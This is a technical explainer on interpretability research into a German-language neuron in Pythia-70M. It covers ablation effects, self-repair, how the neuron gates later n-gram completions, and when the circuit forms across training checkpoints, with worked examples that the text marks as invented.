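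The final normalisation is another reason the parts may not add up to the total. It divides the whole residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, so removing one contribution slightly rescales all the others. McGrath and colleagues show that changes in the scores are additive if this scale is held fixed. The two effects on the loss therefore shouldn't be read as percentages of the total.

Quirke and colleagues found that L3N669's direct and indirect effects are both large on ordinary German text. On their selected trigrams, the damage is mainly indirect, partly because they kept only trigrams for which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The finding on ordinary text doesn't depend on this selection, so it is the stronger evidence that later layers use the neuron for German in general.

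### Can later layers repair the damage?

Ablation can also underestimate what a component does. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, one at a time, in a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred token.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the preferred token than before. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower that token's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

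This is known as self-repair, and its cause remains unclear. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and might have explained self-repair by rewarding backups.

In the simplest case of self-repair, a component adds 2 to the correct token's score, and a backup adds 2 only if the component is removed. The direct effect of removing the component is to lower the score by 2, but the backup adds 2 back, so the total effect is zero. In step 4 of the method above, the component and its backup would both be active, so the score would rise and the loss would fall. Self-repair therefore appears as a negative indirect effect on the loss.

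For L3N669, the average indirect effect on German is a large increase in loss, so layers 4 and 5 make the damage worse on balance. They may still repair some of it. For example, if lost completions raised the loss by 0.25 and a backup lowered it by 0.05, the measured indirect effect would be about 0.20. One could detect such repair by measuring the direct contribution of each later head and feed-forward layer before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers. Pythia-70M has only two layers after the neuron, which leaves less room for repair than in their 32-layer model.

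Self-repair may matter more for the other 228 detectors. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because removing it has little effect. If L3N669 compensates for the loss of a weaker detector, the test will miss that detector's contribution.

### Which tokens does the neuron boost?

The direct effect is simple enough to calculate from the weights. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector $u_v$ in the unembedding matrix, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. Apart from the final normalisation, L3N669 therefore adds

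$$a_t \,(w^{\text{out}} \cdot u_v)$$

to the score of token $v$. The part in brackets is the neuron's direct logit attribution for that token ("logit" is another word for a score before the model converts it into a probability). It is one fixed number per token and doesn't depend on the input.

Suppose the attribution is 0.2 for "und" and 0 for "and". When the neuron's activation is 3, the score for "und" rises by 0.6, which multiplies its probability relative to "and" by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

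Gurnee and colleagues had used the same calculation to interpret neurons that activate on sentence-ending punctuation. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones, as one would expect before a new sentence. The lowercase tokens they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help complete web addresses after a full stop. A researcher who looked only at the text that activates these neurons could easily miss this second use.

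For L3N669, Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in the German parliamentary text and the 200 most frequent in the English, excluding numbers and punctuation. Removing the tokens that were frequent in both languages left 188 for each. On average, the neuron strongly raises the scores of the German tokens and hardly changes those of the English ones. English tokens still become less likely when the neuron is active, because the probabilities must add up to one.

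The neuron makes common German tokens more likely, which fits the probe's finding that it is active on German text. But the averages cover only frequent tokens from two languages, so they don't show whether the neuron also boosts Dutch words or the rarer word pieces that make up much of German text. Since the weights are public, anyone could extend the calculation to the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text.

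The direct effect can't account for everything the neuron does, because L3N669 always adds the same vector to the residual stream, only scaled up or down. After a complete German word, this vector may help make "und" and "der" more likely. It gives those tokens the same kind of boost in the middle of "Schönheit", where neither can come next. To favor "it" only after "ön" and "he", a later part of the model has to combine the German signal with information about the preceding tokens.

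## How the neuron gates later n-gram completions

Quirke and colleagues looked for completions where the model combines L3N669's signal with the preceding tokens. They searched German text for tokens that the model predicts well with the neuron and badly without it.

### Selecting 189 trigrams

They started from places in the text where ablating L3N669 raised the loss a lot through its indirect effect. From these they kept the trigrams that met three conditions:

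- Ablating the neuron raises the total loss on the third token by a large amount.
- The loss on that token is low when the neuron is intact.
- The indirect effect on the loss is larger than the direct effect.

The condition on normal loss excludes tokens that the model never predicted well. If ablation raised the loss on a token from 6 to 9, the increase would be large, but the token's probability would only fall from 0.0025 to 0.0001, so the model was not predicting it well even before ablation. The comparison of effects excludes tokens such as "und", which the neuron mostly boosts directly. The paper gives no numerical cut-offs for "large" and "low".

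A trigram that passes these filters could still have low loss because of something earlier in the passage. Parliamentary speeches repeat names and use many stock phrases, such as "meine sehr verehrten Damen und Herren" ("ladies and gentlemen"). The model might predict the last word of that phrase from its beginning rather than from the two tokens just before it.

Quirke and colleagues therefore tested each trigram again after 20 random common German tokens. These prompts contain no stock phrase or earlier mention of a name. If the model still predicts the third token, it must be using the first two, perhaps with the help of a general signal that the text is German.

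The test also reduces a bias from picking extreme cases. Some places in the original text will show a large ablation effect because of an unusual combination of surrounding words, and that effect should shrink when those words change.

The final set has 189 trigrams. The code and data are public on GitHub, but the paper prints none of the trigrams, so the split of "Schönheit" used here is only an illustration. The paper also doesn't report how many candidates the search covered, so we can't tell whether contextual trigrams are common or rare in German. One could estimate their share by randomly sampling German trigrams that the model completes well and ablating the neuron on each.

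### How much the predictions depend on the neuron

In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the selected trigrams. Most of this increase is indirect, as the selection required. The large number of trigrams that passed all the filters is more informative.

Doubling the loss on a token squares the probability the model assigns to it, so 0.9 would fall to 0.81 and 0.5 to 0.25. The correct token can therefore remain the model's first choice after a 100% rise in loss, especially if its original probability was very high.

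The percentage also exaggerates the contrast with ordinary German text, where loss rises by a little over 10%, because the trigrams were chosen for their low normal loss. With hypothetical normal losses of 3.0 on ordinary German and 0.5 on the trigrams, a 10% rise would add 0.3 per token and a 100% rise would add 0.5, which is less than twice as much.

### A gate as a threshold

A feed-forward neuron can act as a gate if its bias is negative enough that neither the n-gram nor the German signal can activate it alone. Consider a neuron $j$ in layer 4. Setting aside the normalisation of the residual stream, its input is

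$$z_j = e_j + a_t\,(w_j^{\text{in}} \cdot w^{\text{out}}) + b_j$$

As before, $a_t$ and $w^{\text{out}}$ are the activation and output weights of L3N669. The dot product measures how strongly L3N669's output affects neuron $j$'s input. The term $e_j$ is the input from everything else in the residual stream, including the preceding tokens, and $b_j$ is the bias.

The neuron's output is $\text{GELU}(z_j) = z_j\,\Phi(z_j)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

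In an invented example, the two preceding tokens supply evidence of 2.0 if both are right and 1.0 if only one is, and the bias is −3.0. L3N669's activation is 3 on German text and about 0 on English text. The dot product is 0.5, so the German signal is 1.5 for German and about 0 for English.

| Match with the n-gram | German signal | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (2.0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
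| Full (2.0) | 0 | −1.0 | −0.16 |
| Partial (1.0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Partial (1.0) | 0 | −2.0 | −0.05 |
| None (0) | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.10 |
| None (0) | 0 | −3.0 | 0.00 |

The output is positive only when a full match occurs together with the German signal. A partial match in English leaves the input two units below zero, so a lot of stray input would be needed to activate the neuron by mistake. Quirke and colleagues suspect this is why the model gates its n-grams.

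Suppose that each unit of output adds 6 to the score of "it". With a full match, removing the German signal changes the output from 0.35 to −0.16, which lowers the score by about 3. The odds of "it" against any other token then fall by a factor of about 20. Because GELU is slightly negative for inputs below zero, the closed gate slightly lowers the correct token's score instead of leaving it unchanged.

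The gate in this example is soft. If an unusually clear n-gram supplied evidence of 3.5, the output would be 0.35 even with no German signal. The German signal also varies in strength, because L3N669's activation changes from token to token. At an activation of 2, the signal would be 1.0 and a full match would bring the input to zero.

German evidence can also bypass L3N669. If Pythia-70M has heads like the text-summarising ones that *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* describes in GPT-2 Small, they might give a layer 4 neuron some German evidence as part of $e_j$. If they supplied 1.1 of the 1.5 in the example, ablating L3N669 would lower the input only from 0.5 to 0.1, and the gate would stay slightly open. The ablation measures how much the completions depend on L3N669, which may be less than how much they depend on German context.

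### A gate or a sum?

The study's abstract describes late-layer neurons that recognise and continue German n-grams "but which only activate if the German neuron is active". In the workshop abstract, Quirke and colleagues wrote that one role of the German neuron is to "unlock" these n-grams. Both phrases suggest a strict AND, in which the later neurons activate only when both the n-gram and the German signal are present.

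The published results are less specific than this. They are losses with and without the neuron, and the text reports no activations of individual neurons in layers 4 and 5. Removing the neuron could increase the loss a lot even if it doesn't act as a gate. In the earlier example with a single rival, suppose instead that the later layers add 2 to the lead of "it" if the preceding tokens are "ön" and "he", and separately add 2 if L3N669 signals German, whatever the preceding tokens are. The rest of the model contributes −1.

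Removing the neuron reduces the lead from 3 to 1 and raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.31, more than sixfold. The entire increase comes through later layers, but the two sources of evidence simply add together. This trigram could pass every filter, including the test on random prompts.

A sum of this kind is quite plausible. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports many late neurons that raise or lower the scores of a set of related tokens, such as second-person pronouns. A late neuron in Pythia-70M could respond to the German signal by raising the scores of common German word endings. It would help the model complete "Schönheit" without detecting any part of the word.

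To test whether L3N669 gates the completion or just adds to its score, one would measure the score of "it" after "ön" and "he" and after unrelated German tokens, setting the neuron first to its average activation on German text and then to its average on English text. If the effects of the neuron and the preceding tokens add up, switching the neuron changes the score by the same amount in both contexts. If the neuron acts as a gate, the change is much larger after "ön" and "he". The comparison should use scores rather than loss, because loss is a nonlinear function of the scores and can make additive effects look like a gate.

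Testing whether L3N669 gates the later neurons requires changing the German signal while keeping the preceding tokens the same. Recording the later neurons on ordinary text wouldn't be enough, even if some were active only when L3N669 is, because German n-grams rarely occur outside German. A neuron that detected "ön" and "he" without a gate would also be active almost only in German text, where L3N669 is usually active too.

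Quirke and colleagues removed the neuron's signal from German text but did not add it to English text. The reverse experiment would put a trigram after 20 common English tokens and hold L3N669 at its average activation on German text. If the completion is weak in English and the neuron's signal restores it, "unlock" is a fair description of the neuron's effect. If the completion stays weak, the later layers probably also depend on other evidence of German.

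*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) distinguishes necessary circuits from sufficient ones. Removing a necessary circuit removes the behavior, while adding a sufficient one to some minimal, well-understood part of the model produces it. A circuit that performs one essential step is necessary but not sufficient. The evidence on L3N669 is about necessity, since the model needs the neuron's signal to predict these trigrams as well as it normally does.

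### Which later components carry the completions?

Quirke and colleagues describe the circuit as L3N669 together with neurons in later feed-forward layers, but their measure of the indirect effect covers every path through the attention heads and feed-forward neurons of layers 4 and 5. The reported losses therefore don't show how much each part contributes to the effect.

Attention could be involved in two ways. First, to complete "Schönheit", the model needs information about "ön" at the position of "he", and only attention can bring it there. If a head in layer 4 or 5 moves this information, the German signal might affect how strongly it does so. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 models that effectively switch a later head on or off by controlling how much of its attention goes to the first token of the text. Second, heads can carry L3N669's signal forward from earlier German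 tokens, so a neuron in layer 5 receives it even at positions where L3N669 is weakly active.

A simple extension of the existing method would separate these routes. The method overwrites the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 4 and 5 all at once, using outputs saved from the ablated run. The extension would overwrite these four outputs one at a time. If the feed-forward part of layer 5 caused most of the rise in loss, the search would narrow from 4,096 neurons to 2,048.

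In the body of the paper, Quirke and colleagues also qualify the abstract's reference to neurons, noting in parentheses that the contextual n-grams "are not aligned with the neuron basis". Each completion therefore depends on a combination of several neurons, and each of those neurons probably contributes to other completions too. The abstract could still be right about late-layer neurons as a group, but there is unlikely to be a single "Schönheit" neuron that L3N669 turns on.

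Gurnee and colleagues showed in 2023 how such a combination can work. They probed for 21 compound terms, such as "social security", using word pairs that shared only one of the two words as negative examples. For each term, they found many neurons that separated the compound from these pairs almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated n-grams, sometimes more strongly than on the compound.

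Three of the neurons for "social security" were in the same layer, and the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else that Gurnee and colleagues observed. For example, if each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security", the sum is 3. An unrelated phrase that produces an activation of 2 in one neuron would still have to activate the others to reach 3.

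If the German completions work this way, the gate could be spread over several neurons. L3N669 might raise the input of each one slightly, and removing it would weaken them all without fully switching any off. The total change in the score of "it" could be the same as with a single strict gate, so measuring the loss would not show which kind of gate the model uses.

The model may also recognise the n-gram before the German signal is available. Gurnee and colleagues used a simple model to predict that neurons detecting n-grams in superposition would have large input weights and large negative biases. They found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the feed-forward layers, whereas layers 4 and 5 are the last third of Pythia-70M. Neurons in layers 1 and 2 might therefore detect "ön" followed by "he", and the later layers might only combine the result with the German signal. Layer 0 can't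 detect the sequence because its neurons receive only the current token.

Newer methods make it more practical to search for the individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a model's activations into a larger set of features, few of them active at once. They found that the neurons were as sparse a set of features as the autoencoders' and, building on this result, used gradients to trace circuits through neurons. A method like this could rank the neurons in layers 4 and 5 by how much of L3N669's effect on the 189 trigrams passes through each. The ranking would support the abstract's wording if a few neurons carried most of the effect, and the remark about the neuron basis if the effect were spread across many.

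### How other models store n-grams

Some models have neurons dedicated to particular n-grams. *Neurons in Large Language Models* looked for them in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. It counted a neuron as a trigram detector if a set of at most 50 trigrams accounted for at least 95% of the neuron's activations and the neuron was active at least 95% of the time that each of those trigrams appeared. A trigram here is three tokens already in the model's input. To predict "it" from "ön" and "he", a model would only need to detect the two-token sequence.

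The equivalent test for single tokens found 5,351 detectors in the largest model, all in the first half of the network. Most responded to variants of one word. One neuron was active on "weather" and "Weather", where it raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowered the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors similarly lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. A single neuron can therefore recognise an n-gram and continue it, as the German study's abstract describes.

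Some of these detectors could be contextual. The sequence "ön he" nearly always appears in German, so a neuron that required both the sequence and a German signal would be active nearly every time the sequence appeared. It would pass the test as an ordinary detector, and only an intervention would reveal that it depends on the German signal.

Pythia-70M probably has few dedicated neurons for longer n-grams, because it is smaller than the smallest OPT model and larger OPT models had more detectors. The number of trigrams with their own detectors rose sharply at 30 billion parameters. Architecture also matters, since the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises the residual stream at a different point from the others, didn't show the same specialisation. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the remark that no single neuron represents a German n-gram.

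Chang and Bergen looked for n-grams in the weights instead of the neurons. They studied bigram predictions, in which the next token depends only on the current one. In each of several Pythia and GPT-2 models, they kept the token tables and normalisation weights and searched for a subset of the remaining weights that would reproduce these predictions with the rest set to zero.

The search gives each weight $i$ an adjustable number between 0 and 1, $M_i$, which multiplies it. It then minimises

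$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, P_{M}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i M_i}{N}$$

where $P_M$ is the prediction of the model with these multipliers and $N$ is the number of weights. The first term rewards matching the bigram predictions, and the second penalises keeping many weights. During the search, a steepening curve pushes each multiplier towards 0 or 1, so that in the end every weight is either in the subnetwork or out of it.

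For Pythia-70M, the token-by-token losses of the best subnetwork had a correlation of 0.961 with those of true bigram predictions. The full model's losses had a correlation of 0.737, compared with 0.632 for Pythia-1B, so the smaller model's predictions are closer to bigram predictions, at least on the English web text that Chang and Bergen used.

In all the models, the match stopped improving at around 10 million weights. This is a small fraction of a large model, and in Pythia-1B a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the token tables already had a correlation of 0.959. But Pythia-70M has only about 19 million weights outside those tables, so 10 million is more than half of them, and the result does little to show where n-grams are stored in the small model.

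A search this flexible can also find subnetworks that the model doesn't use. When Chang and Bergen randomised all of Pythia-160M except its token tables, they still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.965, about the same as in the trained model. Their ablations are better evidence that the trained model uses its bigram subnetwork. Removing that subnetwork badly damaged the model's predictions and made it generate text that repeated one frequent token. Removing the same number of random weights, distributed the same way across the model, had almost no effect.

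These subnetworks had more weights in the first feed-forward layer than in any other. If Pythia-70M follows this pattern, the residual stream contains a rough prediction of the next token before L3N669 acts. Ablating the neuron would leave this prediction in place, so the ablated loss on a trigram would partly depend on how well the second token alone predicts the third. The trigrams that depend most on L3N669 may be those whose second token is usually followed by a different token in English.

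The bigram subnetworks also changed during training. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation in Pythia-1B was 0.949 at step 4,000 but 0.919 at the end. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly reused these weights for more complex predictions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models fit progressively longer n-grams as training continues, which could explain the reuse.

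Chang and Bergen propose using a bigram subnetwork as a base, adding other circuits to it, and observing how the predictions change. One could add L3N669, the parts that detect German, and the later neurons, then check whether "it" becomes likely after "ön" and "he" only in German. This would test whether the proposed circuit is sufficient. A larger model with a similar language neuron would suit the test better, because in Pythia-70M the bigram subnetwork might already include half of the circuit.

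## The order of formation across training checkpoints

L3N669 formed early in training, but the model did not use it until much later. Quirke and colleagues found this by repeating the probe and the ablation on saved checkpoints of Pythia-70M. They also tracked the loss on their 189 trigrams through training, with and without the neuron ablated.

### The timeline

The table converts the checkpoint numbers used to date events into steps and tokens, assuming the retrained release of the model and counting checkpoints from zero.

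| Checkpoint | Step | Tokens seen | Share of training | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% | Loss drops sharply on German, English and almost all the trigrams; many neurons detect German |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2% | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 3% | Most of the other detectors have stopped detecting German |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by 0.4% |
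| 30 | 20,000 | 42 billion | 14% | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97; until about now, ablating it has a negligible effect on the trigrams |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 billion | 63% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by over 10% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% | Ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

At step 10,000 the neuron was already a good detector, but ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. If that loss was about 3.0, the rise lowers the probability of a typical token by about 1%. The effect of ablation grew at least 25-fold over the rest of training. With the neuron intact, the loss on the trigrams barely improved after the early phase.

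The model learned the trigrams from very little German. If one token in a thousand was German, the model had seen about a million German tokens by step 512. The selected trigrams must therefore be fairly common, and the model may have learned rarer German trigrams later.

Quirke and colleagues called the neuron's own formation gradual in their workshop abstract and mostly rapid in the longer version. The numbers give some support to both descriptions. L3N669 reached an F1 of 0.9 within 3,000 steps, but took up to 17,000 more to reach 0.97. That later improvement cut its shortfall from a perfect score by more than two thirds. Most of the growth in the model's reliance on the neuron came after F1 had peaked, so better detection can't explain that growth.

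### Checking the conversion

In EleutherAI's checkpoint schedule for the retrained model, checkpoint 10 is step 512, and each checkpoint $k$ from 11 onwards is step $1{,}000 \times (k - 10)$.

Quirke and colleagues don't explain their checkpoint numbers, but these can't be steps, because no release has a checkpoint at step 10, 13 or 15. They are almost certainly positions in the list of checkpoints. The library they used, TransformerLens, lets a user load a checkpoint by either its position or its step (*transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*). If they counted from one instead of zero, checkpoint 10 would be step 256 and the later checkpoints would each be 1,000 steps earlier, but the order of formation would be the same.

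Other training runs also provide evidence against the checkpoints being from the early release, in which checkpoint 10 would be at about step 10,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a study of 50 runs of small Pythia models, found that the models began to give better than random answers at around step 1,000. A model that acquired most of its general ability at step 10,000 would be far behind all of them.

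### How sudden was the early phase?

The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so a chart plotted by checkpoint number stretches out early training. Checkpoints 0 to 10 cover 0.4% of training but take up about 7% of the chart. The step number doubles with each checkpoint in that range and rises by 1,000 with each checkpoint after checkpoint 11.

If a loss falls steadily between steps 256 and 3,000, the fall takes up four of the 153 intervals on a chart of evenly spaced checkpoints and looks abrupt. On a fully logarithmic chart of steps, it would take up about a fifth of the width and look gradual. The change can fairly be called sudden if that means it took a few thousand of the 143,000 training steps, but it didn't happen at a single moment.

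The growth of reliance took more than 100,000 steps, making it far slower than the early phase. It occurred where the checkpoints are evenly spaced, so its slowness is not an artifact of the spacing.

The checkpoints are also sparse during the early phase. After step 512, the next ones come at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so two abilities that formed a few hundred steps apart could easily seem to form together. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran into this problem with Pythia-160M in *Copying Before Suppression*. They studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". At step 2,000, the model preferred the right name in only 32% of cases, well below chance, although its overall loss was still falling, and its accuracy soon recovered.

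To see the dip in more detail, they retrained the model and saved it every 50 steps around that time. The lowest point in the new run came at step 2,850. *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports that the losses of the new and original models differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. Two runs can evidently differ early in training and agree closely soon afterwards. The dates for L3N669 before about step 3,000 are therefore approximate and may differ in another run.

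The learning-rate warm-up is another reason for caution, because Quirke and colleagues suspect that it partly explains why the model learned so much at once. During warm-up, Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, rises linearly. It then declines slowly to a tenth of its peak.

A rough calculation supports them. If the warm-up lasts $W$ steps, the learning rate at step $t$ is $t/W$ of its peak, and the model has by then received the equivalent of

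$$\frac{t^2}{2W}$$

steps at the full rate. Suppose that $W$ is 1,430, which is 1% of training and a common choice. The model would have had the equivalent of 23 full steps by step 256, 92 by step 512, 350 by step 1,000 and about 1,285 by step 2,000. Each of these checkpoints comes after several times as much effective training as the one before. Abilities that have nothing to do with each other would then tend to appear within the same few checkpoints, simply because all of them require a few hundred effective steps.

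One could test this by retraining the model with a longer warm-up. If the early phase came later by a corresponding amount, its timing would reflect the optimiser rather than anything about German or trigrams. Biderman and colleagues report that the full training run of the 70M model took 510 GPU-hours, so a 5,000-step experiment would take only about 18.

### Detectors that came and went

During training, 229 neurons, about 2% of those in the model, reached an F1 of 0.85 at some point. Most did so around checkpoint 10 and lost the ability by checkpoint 15 (step 5,000). L3N669 is unusual because it kept improving while the others declined.

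The rise and fall in these neurons' scores is real, because most of them peaked at around the same time. Choosing neurons by their best score can create a false peak, since each neuron will score lower at other checkpoints, but those peaks would be scattered across training.

The evidence that the short-lived detectors were unimportant is weaker. Quirke and colleagues measured the ablation effects for the 229 neurons at every tenth checkpoint. A neuron that detected German only between steps 512 and 5,000 was therefore measured once near the start of that period and not again until step 10,000, after it had ended. The neurons could have mattered at step 2,000 without these measurements showing it. Measuring the effects at checkpoints 11 to 15 would cover the missing period.

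Quirke and colleagues compare these neurons to a similar group in image models. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. For each unit, they calculated a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}} + \epsilon}$$

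Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the category that activates it most, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A unit with averages of 2.0 and 0.5 has an index of 0.6.

Average selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. It fell over the next few passes in the early and middle parts of the network, but stayed high in the last part, which has to produce the category.

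Ranadive and colleagues switched off units from most to least selective at different points in training. In the early and middle parts of the network, this reduced accuracy more at the beginning of training than later, although one of the three parts showed the trend less clearly. Switching off units in random order reduced accuracy even more throughout training, so the selective units were never the most important ones in those parts.

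They then trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity in those parts. A strong penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but a penalty that began after the first pass made little difference. The early burst of selectivity therefore seems to help the network learn, even though it can later do without it. But strongly encouraging selectivity in the first few passes also made the network worse, so some of the harm may come from disturbing early training at all.

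The German detectors follow the same pattern of rising and fading, but Pythia-70M does not have to output "German" as a category. No ablation has yet shown that these neurons mattered even briefly, and nobody has shown that suppressing them would harm the model. The equivalent experiment would penalize German detectors during the first 5,000 steps. If L3N669 still formed and the trigrams still came to depend on it, the short-lived detectors were probably a by-product.

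Ranadive and colleagues also suggest why so many units become selective at once. Early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear function, and they found that its early and late layers represent images similarly, so a feature that helps with the task can appear throughout the network. Something similar could have happened in Pythia-70M, because the language of a text is an easy clue to which tokens are likely.

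### What grows when reliance grows

Reliance is the ablated loss minus the intact loss, so if the intact loss stays flat while reliance rises, the ablated loss must be rising. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Quirke and colleagues found for the trigrams.

| | Step 20,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the neuron intact | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Loss with the neuron ablated | 0.53 | 1.05 |
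| Reliance | 0.01 | 0.55 |

Without the neuron, the model in this example gives the right token a probability of 0.59 at step 20,000 but only 0.35 at the end of training. So besides adding a new way to complete the trigrams, the model either lost an old way that worked without L3N669 or changed it to depend on the neuron.

Reliance is therefore a poor measure of benefit. The loss improved by only 0.02 over the whole period, and the neuron might not have caused even that, although the last column shows a reliance of 0.55. To measure the benefit, one would hold L3N669 at its English average from step 20,000 and train the model to the end. If the loss on the trigrams still ended at 0.50, the model would not have needed the neuron to predict them, however much the normal model relies on it.

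Reliance on the neuron may also have grown because later layers learned to respond to its signal, or because the signal itself became stronger. If the gap between the neuron's German and English activations doubled, or its output weights did, ablating the neuron would have a larger effect even if nothing changed in the later layers. F1 would not reflect this, because it depends only on how well a cut-off separates the two languages. A neuron with activations of 0.2 on German and 0 on English can have the same F1 as one with activations of 2 and 0.

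The neuron's own output seems to have changed. Its direct effect, which bypasses the later layers, is large in the finished model, but at step 10,000 its total effect on German was only 0.4%. Unless large direct and indirect effects cancelled out at that step, the direct effect must have grown. The neuron probably came to write a stronger signal, or one that better matched common German tokens. Another possibility is that other neurons were boosting the same tokens at step 10,000, so removing this one hardly affected the loss.

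One can compare the two sources by moving weights between checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin did this for an attention head that lowers the score of the repeated name ("John" in the example) in the finished model. They copied the head's final weights into the checkpoint from the dip. Across three model sizes, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement the model would make by the end of training. For L3N669, one could copy its final weights into the step-20,000 checkpoint and ablate it there. If the trigrams became much more dependent on it, the later layers were ready to use the signal and the neuron was too weak. If they didn't, the later layers probably still had to change, although the transplanted weights might also fail because they don't fit the earlier model's representations.

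### Tracing the circuit backwards

Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams on which ablating the neuron had a large effect. They don't say which checkpoint they used to choose them, but if it was the final one, this selection could exaggerate how much the effect grew during training.

In a hypothetical model, 200 of 10,000 German trigrams depend on the neuron at any one time, each with a reliance of 0.5. The set of 200 changes slowly during training. The 200 that depend on the neuron at the end have an average reliance of 0.5 at that point. Early in training, only about four of them would have depended on it, so their average would have been 0.01. That average would rise fiftyfold even though the model as a whole relied on the neuron equally throughout.

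Selecting the tokens may have made the trigram curve for L3N669 steeper, but the model's overall reliance on the neuron did increase. The effect on ordinary German text, where nobody selected the tokens, also grew from 0.4% to over 10%.

Choosing L3N669 raises a similar problem, because it is the German detector with the largest effect, and a neuron picked for its final importance will tend to look less important earlier. Another neuron might have served the same function first. This is unlikely, since ablating most of the other 228 detectors had no noticeable effect at any checkpoint that Quirke and colleagues sampled. They mention a few others that lasted and also became important gradually.

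A group of neurons could still have carried the German signal earlier in training. If later layers read it from 20 neurons at step 10,000 and mostly from L3N669 by the end, the model's reliance on L3N669 would grow even if its reliance on the signal as a whole did not. Ablating all the German detectors together at each checkpoint would show whether reliance on the whole signal also grew.

Dahiya and Blondin avoided some of these problems by working both forwards and backwards through training. They used one set of prompts to identify the heads that caused the dip in the checkpoint where it occurred, then tested those heads on another set. They also picked the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished model and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. At the dip in Pythia-160M, less than 1% of this head's attention went to the repeated name, so tracing it could not have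 revealed what was causing the errors. For the German circuit, the equivalent would be to choose trigrams that the model completes well at step 20,000, regardless of the effect of ablation, and follow them through later checkpoints.

A summary curve for 189 trigrams could also hide sudden changes in individual trigrams. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that the loss on individual pieces of text can drop or jump suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. Each trigram might start to depend on L3N669 within a few thousand steps, and the circuit would then form gradually only because the trigrams changed at different times. Plotting the 189 curves separately would show whether this happened.

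### Would another run show the same order?

The timeline comes from one model and apparently one training run. Biderman and colleagues trained each Pythia model once because they judged that repeating the whole suite with many random seeds would be "ruinously expensive". Van der Wal and colleagues have since trained nine more copies of the 70M model, each with different starting weights and a different arrangement of the training text. Every copy has checkpoints at the same 154 training steps as the original.

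These runs go through the same broad stages of training. Van der Wal and colleagues describe an initial learning phase from about step 1,000 to step 10,000 and a second phase from there to step 100,000. In the initial phase, properties such as parts of speech quickly become easier to read from the model's internal representations. L3N669 fits this pattern. It learned to detect German mostly in the initial phase, and most of the measured growth in reliance on it came in the second.

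Individual answers are less consistent across runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If internal circuits follow the same pattern, the early appearance of German detectors is more likely to recur in other runs than the late reliance on one of them.

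The model's small size complicates this further. In the second phase, performance fell in every size that van der Wal and colleagues trained except the largest, which has 410 million parameters. They connect this to saturation, a known problem in which a small model gets worse late in training because its internal vectors are too narrow for its large vocabulary. In the results of Biderman and colleagues, the original Pythia-70M's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage also fell, from 21.4% at step 93,000 to 18.5% at the end of training. Reliance on L3N669 therefore grew while the model was losing some of its other abilities. The two changes may be unrelated. Studying a German neuron in the 410M model would be a good test of this, since that model did not decline.

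The best evidence on how far learning follows a common order comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, which covers 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It approximates the log-probability that a model gives to each word $w$ by a weighted sum:

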